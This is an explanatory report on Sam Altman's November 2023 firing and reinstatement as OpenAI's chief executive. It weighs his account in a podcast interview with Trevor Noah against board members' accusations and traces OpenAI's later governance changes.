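# Sam Altman's December 2023 interview with Trevor Noah about being fired and reinstated at OpenAI

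## The firing, the return, and what was known when the interview appeared

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board of directors fired him. Investors and executives pressed the directors to reverse the decision, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and late the following Tuesday the two sides agreed that he would return. On 7 December the comedian Trevor Noah released an episode of his podcast *What Now?* with Altman as the guest. It was one of his first long interviews after the firing.

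In the interview, Altman spoke as one party to a dispute, and the other party had said almost nothing in public by then. How far readers can rely on his account depends partly on who had the power to dismiss him, what happened over those five days, and what he accepted in order to return, none of which he had to explain to Noah.

### A charity in control of a business

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a charity in December 2015 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the public's benefit. AGI is roughly a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. By 2017 the founders feared that donations would not cover the cost of developing it. Much of this history is in the court record because Musk later sued OpenAI and its leaders. The court set out the undisputed facts in its January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*.

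After Musk left the board in 2018, the remaining founders set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times the amount invested for the first round of investors. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of its mission and principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. OpenAI then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary.

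Microsoft became OpenAI's largest backer. According to the court, it agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019 in return for rights to as much as $20 billion, $2 billion in 2021 for as much as $12 billion, and $10 billion in January 2023 for, initially, as much as $60 billion. An article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment, but by the court's figures it was 20 times.

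Investors had no say over management decisions, as Fortune (2025) noted, and no seat on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the whole organization. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reported that investors, unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked. The directors had no duty to earn investors a return, and their primary duty under the charter was to humanity. The bylaws of January 2016 allowed a majority of the board to add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the business, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

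The business under the nonprofit's control kept its capped-profit form until October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In 2023, nonprofit control gave the board nearly complete formal power over a company that depended on others for money and, in Microsoft's case, for computing power as well. Confino pointed out during the crisis that Microsoft could withhold that computing power, which gave it more influence than its formal rights did.

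On the morning of 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Brockman, the board's chairman and the company's president; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. Departures earlier in the year had shrunk the board from nine members, so four votes made a majority. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to fire Altman.

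### From the video call to the agreement

The fullest early account of the week is a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. It reports that the four directors voted to fire Altman in a video call of about 15 minutes on Thursday 16 November, and that they moved fast and in secret because they feared he would rally his network against them if he heard of the plan.

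Around noon the next day Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, joined a video call that he expected to be with Sutskever. The three independent directors were also on the call, but Brockman was not. Brockman gave the first public description of the call that night in posts on X, which the Associated Press carried in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023). He wrote that Sutskever had told Altman he was fired, and had told Brockman in a separate call shortly afterwards that he was off the board. Brockman was the board's chairman, who would normally decide when it met, but he had not known of the meeting.

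The directors said publicly that a "deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023). They said they no longer had confidence in him, but gave no examples of his lack of candor. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would serve as interim chief executive during the search for a permanent one. Brockman was to step down as chair and keep his job, but he quit the same day.

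Reports differ by some minutes on when Microsoft learned of the firing. Confino, citing Axios, put it a minute before the public announcement. The Economist reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard shortly before Altman did. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, in the artificial intelligence newsletter *The Batch*, said the board briefed Microsoft shortly after Altman's call. In all three accounts, Microsoft had no say in the decision, though it had committed $13 billion to OpenAI.

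That afternoon the directors spoke by phone to about 15 OpenAI executives. They said that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons; the company's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said in public. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner replied that the destruction of the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". The employees' letter to the board three days later, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, gave the wording as "would" rather than "could". The remark is defensible as a reading of the charter, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to the survival of a business. But the executives worked for that business, and employees held a share in its profits. The executives demanded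 that the board resign that night.

By Saturday morning the directors were looking for a way to steady the company. D'Angelo and McCauley called Altman, now back in San Francisco, and asked for his help. More than two dozen supporters gathered at his house to lobby for his return. Murati joined them and told the board she could no longer serve as interim chief executive. On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices expecting to get his job back, and he and his allies gave the directors until 10 a.m. to resign. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo said they were open to his return if the sides could agree on new directors, but they could not agree. They also argued over whether Altman should rejoin the board and whether a law firm should review his leadership.

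That evening the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch who had argued for developing AI slowly. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and invited other OpenAI employees to follow. The offer took away the board's main advantage. Until then, employees who left over the firing had to give up a job at the best-known company in the field, but now they could do the same work under Altman at Microsoft.

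The staff letter came out on Monday 20 November. Early reports gave more than 500 signatures, and by the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The signers called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They also complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her, a passage that appears in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors (they suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman), that all the current directors then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return.

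The letter's threat to leave was a little less firm than most headlines suggested. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* quoted the signers as writing that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. They then wrote that they would take this step "imminently" unless the board met their terms. Nobody can know how many would have gone. The letter is good evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, or at least wanted the company to hold together, but poor evidence on whether he had been candid with the board, because most of the signers had no direct knowledge of that.

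Murati and Sutskever were among those who signed. Sutskever had told Altman three days earlier that he was fired, and he still sat on the board whose resignation he was now demanding. That morning he posted on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). In these lines, he did not withdraw the charge that Altman had not been candid.

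Investors had no votes, so they applied pressure in other ways. Several venture capital backers explored legal action, The Irish Times reported, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. Nadella said he would back Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. The three remaining directors held out through Monday. On Tuesday, D'Angelo and Altman talked, and D'Angelo proposed Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, as a new director. Altman liked the idea, and they had a deal by late that night, which was 21 November in California and already 22 November on the East Coast.

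### The terms of the return

OpenAI first announced only an "agreement in principle", as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO, establishes new board*. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* that the formal reinstatement followed on 29 November, with published messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. Altman became chief executive again, Murati went back to her old post, and Brockman returned to help run the company. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor chaired the new three-member board, which also included Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

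Altman gave up the board seat he had wanted and agreed to an independent investigation of his leadership and dismissal. In his message, Taylor committed the new board to an independent committee that would oversee "a review of the recent events". But Altman got his job back, and three of the four people who had voted to remove him lost their board seats.

The new board drew criticism at once. Governance specialists interviewed for *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) said it was too small and had too few people who understood the debates about AI. MacLellan also noted that it was now all male. OpenAI had called it an "initial" board, which implied that more directors would follow.

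In his own message, Altman wrote warmly about nearly everyone, saying he bore Sutskever "zero ill will" and thanking Toner and McCauley for their work on the settlement. He also told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, which was a claim about the final count. According to *The Batch*, Brockman, three senior researchers and dozens of others had resigned on the first day. Altman thanked the three researchers in the same message for rejoining. He wrote nothing about what the board had accused him of.

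### What the public knew on 7 December

When Noah's episode came out, the only public reason given by the board that fired Altman was still the phrase from 17 November. No director had given an example of something Altman had concealed or misstated, and OpenAI had declined to tell the Associated Press what the alleged lack of candor concerned. An internal memo that reporters obtained in the first days described "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", which restated the charge in milder terms but added no facts.

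The press had begun to report possible reasons for the firing, mostly from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's sources said that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed over how fast to commercialize AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public, and that the disagreement had come to a head at OpenAI's first developer conference, earlier in November. The New York Times reported that Sutskever had worried that Altman was bringing technology to market too quickly. The Economist called the directors' reasons "murky" and guessed at a quarrel over new products and safety. These reports suggested a dispute about the pace of AI development, whereas the board had accused Altman of failing to be honest with its members. The dispute and the accusation could be connected, but nobody in a position to know had yet shown how.

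The outside review had hardly started when the episode appeared. The next day, 8 December, Taylor announced that he and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The Times reconstruction, which described the secret vote and the call with the executives, also came out just after the interview, so Noah's first listeners did not have it.

The same article reports that Altman and some of his advisers were still angry that week and wanted his name cleared. Ron Conway, an investor and friend, asked him whether he had a plan to stop the speculation about why he had lost his job. In a text message directly relevant to the interview, Altman replied that he was working on it with the new board: "They really want silence but i think important to address soon."

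## What Altman told Noah

Altman had told Conway that he wanted to address the firing soon, and Noah's podcast gave him more than an hour to do so. The fullest press account, the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Altman tells Trevor Noah what he really thinks about his ouster*, describes the two men talking at a wooden table in what seemed to be OpenAI's office. The episode's listing, What Now? with Trevor Noah's *Sam Altman*, described a "candid and revealing conversation" about the phone call, the events that followed and their emotional toll, as well as ChatGPT and the future of AI. According to the listing, Altman had got his job back "just 12 days ago". If those days are counted from the 21 November deal, the recording took place around 3 December, a few days before the release.

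### The call and the weekend

Noah asked Altman where he was when he got the news and what he was going through. Altman said he was in his hotel room in Las Vegas and took a call with "no idea what it was gonna be", and the board fired him. He never saw the racing he had come for. None of the press accounts quotes him on what the directors said on the call or whether he asked them for a reason.

Altman told Noah that being fired was painful, but "confusion was just the dominant emotion at that point", and that he felt as if he were in a fog, according to a Fox Business report that the Mammoth Times carried as *OpenAI's Sam Altman opens up about shock firing*. *Sam Altman Got So Many Texts After Being Fired* (Tangermann, 2023) quotes him as saying that the board fired him in an "unprecedentedly, in my opinion, crazy way".

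Within half an hour, Altman had received so many messages that his phone was unusable. He recalled in Business Insider India's *Sam Altman says his iPhone broke after being fired from OpenAI* (2023) that iMessage stopped working for a while, then delivered messages late, then marked everything as read. "Everyone" was calling, he said, including Microsoft. After Brockman and a few other prominent employees quit, he began to hear from people who wanted to work with him wherever he went next. Their messages matter more to the story than the broken phone that made the headlines. By his account, they were writing to him before he flew home, so he had reason to think, three days before the staff letter, that some of OpenAI's staff would follow him.

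Altman told Noah that at first he was not thinking at all about returning to OpenAI. He collected himself and decided that he could move on and work on AGI somehow, though he was still trying to be supportive of the company while he worked out what was happening. He flew to California to meet some people, still intending to move on, and stayed up most of that night in "tons of conversations".

Nobody else can confirm what he was thinking that Friday evening. The claim is plausible, since the directors had given him no hint that they might reverse their decision, but it applies to less than a day. On Saturday morning, he said, "a couple of the board members called me" and asked if he wanted to talk about coming back. This matches the New York Times reconstruction of the call from D'Angelo and McCauley.

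Altman told Noah that he had "really complicated feelings" about the directors' invitation to return, and that it was "very clarifying" to find in the end that his answer was yes. In January 2025 he gave Bloomberg an angrier account, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #10*. He said he was "supermad" and refused, then agreed to return only if the whole board quit. The two accounts are compatible, because complicated feelings can include fury, but in the press reports of what he told Noah, he doesn't mention any condition for returning.

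### "Super unfair"

Altman's sharpest criticism of the board was that "the way it was handled" felt "super unfair". He had grounds for saying so, since the board voted in secret and gave him no warning. Even people who thought the directors were right to fire him could agree that they did it badly.

Altman's complaint was about how the board handled his firing, though, while the board's charge was about what he had told its members before 17 November. A board can handle a dismissal badly and still have a good reason for it, so his complaint could be entirely fair without settling whether he had been candid.

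Noah remarked that Altman had said nothing disparaging about OpenAI after the firing, and that it seemed to have hurt him. Altman said he expected to recover, but that it would be strange not to be affected. He said he cared mainly about AGI and his family, but also a great deal about OpenAI, its people and its users. He called the firing "unbelievably painful" and said the only comparable experience in his life was his father's death, which was also sudden but much worse. After that death, too, he had been busy dealing with the aftermath, and about a week passed before he could take in what had happened.

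Altman told Noah he was "still a little bit in shock" and expected to have many more feelings about what had happened once he had time to process it. That is a reason to treat the interview as an early account, given when his memory of the weekend was fresh but, by his own description, he had hardly begun to think it through.

### Safety, and who decides

Altman told Noah that AI would help to "combat injustice in the world", because developers could make it far less racist, sexist and biased than people. Noah asked whether anyone could make AI completely safe, and what Altman's nightmare scenario was. Altman answered that safety is a balance of risks and benefits, noting that people still fly although planes occasionally crash, and still take medicines that have side effects. He expected things to "go really wrong with AI", but said that people had to prevent existential risks, meaning the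 chance that AI could wipe out humanity as nuclear weapons might.

In both of his examples, aircraft and drugs, a regulator can overrule the manufacturer by grounding the plane or withdrawing the drug. OpenAI's nonprofit board was meant to be a similar check, and it had just used its power to fire Altman. Neither man draws this connection in the press accounts, which also don't quote Altman on how the board should work. The listing's phrase about AI's potential for evil "if not governed properly" refers to the technology, not to OpenAI. Altman did say that OpenAI's governance structure clearly had a problem, but he said it to The Verge a week earlier.

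### Noah's challenge and the note

Time magazine had just named Altman its CEO of the Year and Taylor Swift its Person of the Year. Altman told Noah that he was happy for Swift and did not envy her. He said he had already had more attention that year than he would have liked in a lifetime, and that it had sometimes been hard on his personal life.

In the closing minutes, Noah discussed the award and the power Altman would have over the future. *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him* (Mollman, 2023) gives the passage in full. Noah implored Altman to "continue to remember that feeling you had when you were fired", because Altman was creating a technology that would put many people in a similar position. Noah said he could see that Altman had "that humanity" in him and hoped he would constantly think about it as he worked.

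Altman replied that he had already written something down. Early on Saturday morning, when he could not sleep, he had asked himself what he could learn that would help him to be better when other people went through a similar thing and "blame me like I'm blaming the board right now". The Los Angeles Times took this to be the morning after the firing, which fits the sleepless first night he had described. If so, he wrote the note when, by his own account, he did not expect to return to OpenAI. But he had told himself the evening before that he would go on building AGI somewhere, which may explain why he was already picturing others blaming him for the loss of their jobs.

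The evidence for the note is Altman's word, and the story suits the occasion very well, since he says that at his lowest point he was thinking about how to treat others. It may still be true. In the note, Altman also considers a quite narrow question, which is how he should behave if he were in the board's place and others were angry with him. He does not consider whether the board had a case against him.

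Noah was comparing how it feels to lose a job without warning, and the comparison holds up because that is a shock for a chief executive too. The circumstances otherwise have little in common. Altman had people asking to join him within hours, an offer from Microsoft by the end of the weekend and his old job back in five days. Someone who loses a job to AI should expect none of this. The directors had also accused Altman of a fault, whereas a worker replaced by software may have done nothing wrong.

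The job losses Noah had in mind were widely discussed in the industry that autumn, and Altman had often warned about them. At a Wall Street Journal conference in October, he had said that people would have to act to manage the transition. At the same event Khosla, the early OpenAI investor, predicted that within ten years AI would be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of existing jobs. Compared with forecasts on that scale, Altman's answer to Noah was modest. He described how he would conduct himself when people blamed him but, in Mollman's account, did not say what OpenAI or anyone else might do for the people affected.

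Altman then said that there were "a lot of useful single lessons", but he singled out the empathy that the experience had given him and his "recompilation of values". He called both a blessing in disguise that had been painful to gain. Programmers recompile a program after changing its code, to translate the new code into a form that a computer can run. Altman was therefore saying that his values had changed, or at least that he had gone back over them. He doesn't say which ones in any of the press accounts.

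These lessons are about character. The board had just accused Altman of misleading it, so he might also have drawn lessons about what to tell directors and when. He came closer to that in the Bloomberg interview more than a year later, when he said he had learned from how badly some directors took his attempts to get them off the board.

### An unsworn account to a friendly host

Noah was openly sympathetic to Altman. He promoted the episode with a grinning emoji and a joke about "Open AI's newest and most promising CEO", which IBTimes UK reproduced in *Sam Altman Opens Up About His Painful Firing From OpenAI* (2023), and he thanked Altman for his time. The Los Angeles Times found the conversation amiable and described even the challenge about jobs as friendly, if pointed. The tone suited Noah's questions, since people will probably describe a recent painful experience more fully to a warm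 host than to a hostile one. But nobody from the 2023 board was there to dispute Altman's account, and he was not under oath, so he could leave out whatever he liked.

The press coverage gives no sign that Altman responded to the charge that he was "not consistently candid". None of the six reports on the episode cited here contains a denial, an explanation or an admission. Journalists who quoted the interview at length still wrote that they did not know why the board had fired him. Tangermann listed possible conflicts of interest, a secret research project and internal disagreements as explanations, but could not choose among them. IBTimes UK added that Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, had said he still had no idea. If Altman had answered the charge, reporters would have led with his answer rather than with his phone.

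Altman had reason to keep quiet about the substance of the accusation whether or not it was true, so his silence is not a confession. The outside review of his conduct was still pending and, as he had told Conway, the new board wanted silence. He also had reason to talk about everything else, because a sympathetic account of the weekend could help clear his name.

The interview is therefore good evidence of how Altman wanted people to see the firing, as a bewildering and painful event that he had learned from and did not resent. Much of his account is also accurate in outline. Other people confirm that he was in Las Vegas, that Brockman and others quit, and that directors contacted him on Saturday. Fortune's *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (2024) reports that he told a similar story at Davos the next month, saying that the firing had caught him "off guard". His repeating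 this adds little support, but the directors had taken care to keep him from finding out beforehand, which is better evidence that he was surprised.

His surprise is weak evidence about why they fired him. An honest chief executive would have been surprised by that call, and so would one who had misled his directors without knowing that they had noticed. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that year that the four directors who voted against him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. Directors who thought that would have had good reason to hide their plan from him, and he would have been just as confused whether or not they were right about him.

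## What Altman later said about governance and trust, and what OpenAI changed

Five months before the board fired him, Altman had described its power to do so as a safeguard. At Bloomberg's technology summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023, the journalist Emily Chang asked him why people should trust him with so much power. Fast Company Middle East quotes him as replying, "You shouldn't. No one person should be trusted here." He said he had no super-voting shares, which let some founders outvote all other shareholders, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Analytics India Magazine reports that he also wanted the board to be "democratised to include all of humanity" over time. Robison (2023) reported from the same event that he held no equity in OpenAI and said he already had "enough money".

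In that answer, Altman was asking that somebody be able to remove the chief executive and that whoever holds that power answer to the public. The directors used that power in November, but the public had no way to hold them to account. After his return, Altman talked mostly about this lack of public accountability.

### His statements about the structure

When Altman formally returned at the end of November 2023, he told The Verge that OpenAI's governance structure clearly had a problem. In Axios' *Altman*, dated 30 November, he called improving that structure the new board's "highest priority" and said the options included ending nonprofit control. He would not yet draw lessons from the firing, because he had only "a bunch of half-formed thoughts". Within days he told Noah about empathy and his changed values, so he was evidently more willing to discuss personal lessons than institutional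 ones.

Altman had a more definite complaint by mid-January 2024, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He recalled thinking on the day he was fired that it was "wild" but that "this is the structure", and said the board "did have all of the power there", Fortune reported. He said the board had "got to have some accountability too". He wanted to fill the board before looking at the structure.

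Altman gave his fullest account to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024. He says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* that directors of most companies answer to shareholders, but directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves" unless someone writes other rules. He would have liked OpenAI's board to answer "to the world as a whole", as far as that was practical, but he proposed no way of doing it. He also criticized the board's membership. Departures had left only six directors, who could not agree on whom to add, and he thought few of them had much board experience.

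In his essay *Reflections*, published on 5 January 2025, Altman (2025) kept only his criticism of the board's membership. He wrote that he had learned the importance of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience", and that good governance takes "a lot of trust and credibility". He no longer asked whom the board should answer to. He still worried about concentrated power, though. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) warned that a few might come to hold power in the future, which is close to what he had told Chang three years before.

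### His statements about the directors and himself

Altman has never accepted that the board was right to fire him. He told Noah that the way it handled the matter was "super unfair", told Fridman that he had thought it "a really bad decision" at the time, and told Bloomberg Businessweek in January 2025 that he disagreed with all the directors' specific conclusions and actions.

He has also kept saying that he did not know why the board fired him. He told Axios he would "like to understand it better" and hoped that the outside review would help. More than a year later, in *Reflections*, he wrote that nobody on his side had been able to get "satisfactory answers" during the crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks Altman has a much better idea of what happened than he lets on. The Bloomberg interview gives this some support. When the interviewer asked about the phrase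 "consistently candid", Altman said he had objected to what he saw as conflicts of interest and other problematic behavior by several directors, and that they had not liked how he tried to remove them, adding, "Lesson learned on that."

Altman judged the directors' motives more kindly than their decision. He told Fridman that they were "well-meaning people on the whole" who had made poor choices under pressure. In an interview with Bloomberg, he even defended Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, calling it "what courage of convictions actually looks like". Press accounts of the Noah episode include no such judgment of motives, so he may have reached it later or left it out of that interview.

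Altman was still angry, however, in the same Bloomberg interview. He said former directors had leaked "fake news", and Quartz highlighted his accusation of "real deception" over the appointment of Emmett Shear, which came when he believed the board was about to take him back. Ten months earlier, he had told Fridman that the dominant emotion of the weekend was "love, not hate", apart from the Sunday night when Shear was appointed. A reader who had only the Noah and Fridman interviews would underestimate how much Altman resented the board.

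Altman's account changed most in how much responsibility he accepted. In coverage of the Noah interview, he admits no fault. On 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review, he told reporters that he could have handled a dispute with one former director "with more grace and care", and apologized. In *Reflections*, he called the firing "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He also told Bloomberg he regretted demanding that the whole board quit.

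Altman's next admission came in April 2026, under much heavier pressure. The New Yorker had published an investigation of him that drew on memos by Sutskever and other colleagues. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Days later someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. In a blog post on 11 April, he called the article "incendiary" and wondered whether the attack showed "the power of words and narratives", according to NonZero Newsletter. But he apologized to people he had hurt and admitted many mistakes. Kotova reports that he was not proud of his fear of conflict or his behavior in clashes with the previous board.

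That concedes far more than Altman did in the Noah interview, but it still falls short of the board's charge. He has admitted to clumsiness, haste and a dislike of confrontation, but he has not said that he misled the directors. The closest he came was in the Bloomberg interview, where he denied doing anything "sneaky" but acknowledged that, because he was moving fast, "the board did not understand the full picture". A board has much the same problem whether its chief executive withholds information on purpose or simply fails to provide it.

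When Fridman asked whether the firing had made him more hesitant to trust people, Altman said yes. He described himself as an extremely trusting person who had always preferred to live with his guard down, and said he disliked having to plan for bad scenarios. Mowshowitz, replying in thezvi, welcomed the change because he preferred that someone building AGI be paranoid about what could go wrong. Neither man was discussing the board's question of whether other people could trust Altman.

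### Bad design or weak enforcement

In Altman's view, the crisis came from giving great power to a small, inexperienced board with nothing to check it. Its six members, deadlocked over whom to add, could remove the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars without consulting anyone who had a stake in it or explaining themselves afterwards. If they had sat on more boards, they might have foreseen how staff and investors would respond. Microsoft's Satya Nadella drew a similar lesson that week, saying "Surprises are bad," and Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted governance changes.

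Mowshowitz agrees that nonprofit boards answer to nobody and calls this "a fundamentally unsolved problem", but adds that someone has to have the final say. He also faults the directors for never telling their side of the story. His main objection is to what Altman did after the vote. When Altman told Fridman that his company had "very nearly got destroyed", Mowshowitz answered that this was Altman's choice. Altman could have backed Murati while the board looked for an outside successor, or asked the staff to work under Shear. Instead, he and his allies set public deadlines and demanded that the directors resign. This helped defeat the board's use of its power to fire him, a power he had praised in June.

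Altman answers that he did not fight at first and considered returning only after directors called him. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*, describes how Conway and Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, talked Altman out of starting another company. Chesky told him he should be willing to "fight back at least a little more". The staff also made up their own minds. At Davos, Altman stressed that by leaving they "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many of them was most of their wealth. But Microsoft had offered to match their pay, and the surest way to protect the equity was to get Altman back, so the staff had reason to support his return out of self-interest as well as loyalty.

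The critics have the stronger argument about power, because a board with too much power should have won, and this one lost within five days to people who had no vote. Altman conceded to Fridman that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure". He thought he could defend everything he had done, but admitted that it was now harder to look someone in the eye and say that the board could just fire him.

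His point about experience is stronger. A more experienced board might have prepared a successor, warned Microsoft and given the staff reasons they could weigh, and it might then have prevailed. Even so, no rule can oblige employees to stay. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but the company's value depended on several hundred employees who could follow him out. Making the board answer to shareholders would not have helped either, because investors were among those pressing for his return.

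### The larger board and the new company

OpenAI first changed who sat on its board. Altman told Fridman that he and the old directors had picked Taylor and Summers "on the battlefield", with no time for a rigorous process. On 8 March 2024 the new board grew from three members to seven, adding Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart; and Altman himself. He had told Axios in November that he could imagine "plenty of scenarios" in which he was not on the board.

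OpenAI took longer to change its structure. In December 2024 it proposed to hand control of the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to leave the nonprofit with charitable work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign by advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the plan, judged the result much better than the proposal but weaker than the structure it replaced.

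OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, its business became OpenAI Group, and it removed the caps on investors' profits. By OpenAI's figures, at closing the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt the Foundation to favor speed over caution.

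The old nonprofit managed the whole business and put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Now the Group's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders only on safety and security. On those issues, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and met no resistance (Not For Private Gain, 2026). This is some evidence that the check works, though OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why.

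### Who can remove him now

OpenAI does not specify who may dismiss the chief executive. In a Delaware corporation, the board normally makes that decision, which here means the directors of OpenAI Group. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined that board in July 2026, bringing it to nine members including Altman, so a simple majority would take five votes.

If the Group's directors refused to act, the Foundation could replace them, since it alone appoints them and can remove them at any time. In practice this second route adds little, because everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sits on the Group's. The agreements with the attorneys general required another Foundation-only director by late October 2026. As of September OpenAI had not named one, the Foundation had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain had found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

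Shareholders gained a limited power to remove directors, which they lacked in 2023. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the closing percentages, the other shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined votes to remove a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep.

Directors therefore answer to more people than they did in 2023, which partly addresses Altman's complaint. The restructuring does not address the weakness his critics identified. Employees can still leave together, and they and Microsoft now own ordinary shares with no cap on their gains, so both have more to lose if a dismissal alarms the market. Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thinks the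 present directors are pressing harder for returns.

OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which would add to that pressure. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that the conflict between the duty to the charity and the wish for profit will end in a legal reckoning at ordinary investors' expense. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its power to appoint and remove directors after the listing.

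## What the board members said, and where the accounts conflict

On the day Noah released his episode, The Wall Street Journal published an interview in which Helen Toner gave her side of the firing for the first time. Robison (2023) summarized it for Fortune in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. Toner said the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of AI safety. She would not discuss specific incidents, but she described the pressure on her during the crisis. She said a company lawyer told her that the firing might cause OpenAI to collapse, and that she would breach her duties as a director unless she resigned at once. She called this an "intimidation tactic".

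On 7 December, each side was complaining about how the other had treated it. Toner gave her examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty nearly six months later.

### Toner's examples, and the replies

On the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of years of "withholding information" and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She gave four main examples, and an outside commentator checked each against the public record in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*.

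Her best-known example was that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. Altman replied that OpenAI had seen it as a low-key research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had often discussed release plans with the board. Taylor and Summers also pointed to the model's age when they answered Toner in The Economist. The commentator accepted her claim but doubted that it mattered much unless the board had told Altman to report such launches. However, Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness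 in his lawsuit, but she had no part in the vote to fire Altman.

Toner also said Altman never told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund, while "constantly" presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI answered that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly, had always meant this to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment in the fund. He gave up ownership by April 2024. The commentator found public statements by Altman that he had no equity in OpenAI, but none that he had no financial interest at all. Toner may have been referring to what he told the board in private. If OpenAI's answer is true, Altman made no money from the fund, but that doesn't explain why he didn't tell the directors he owned it.

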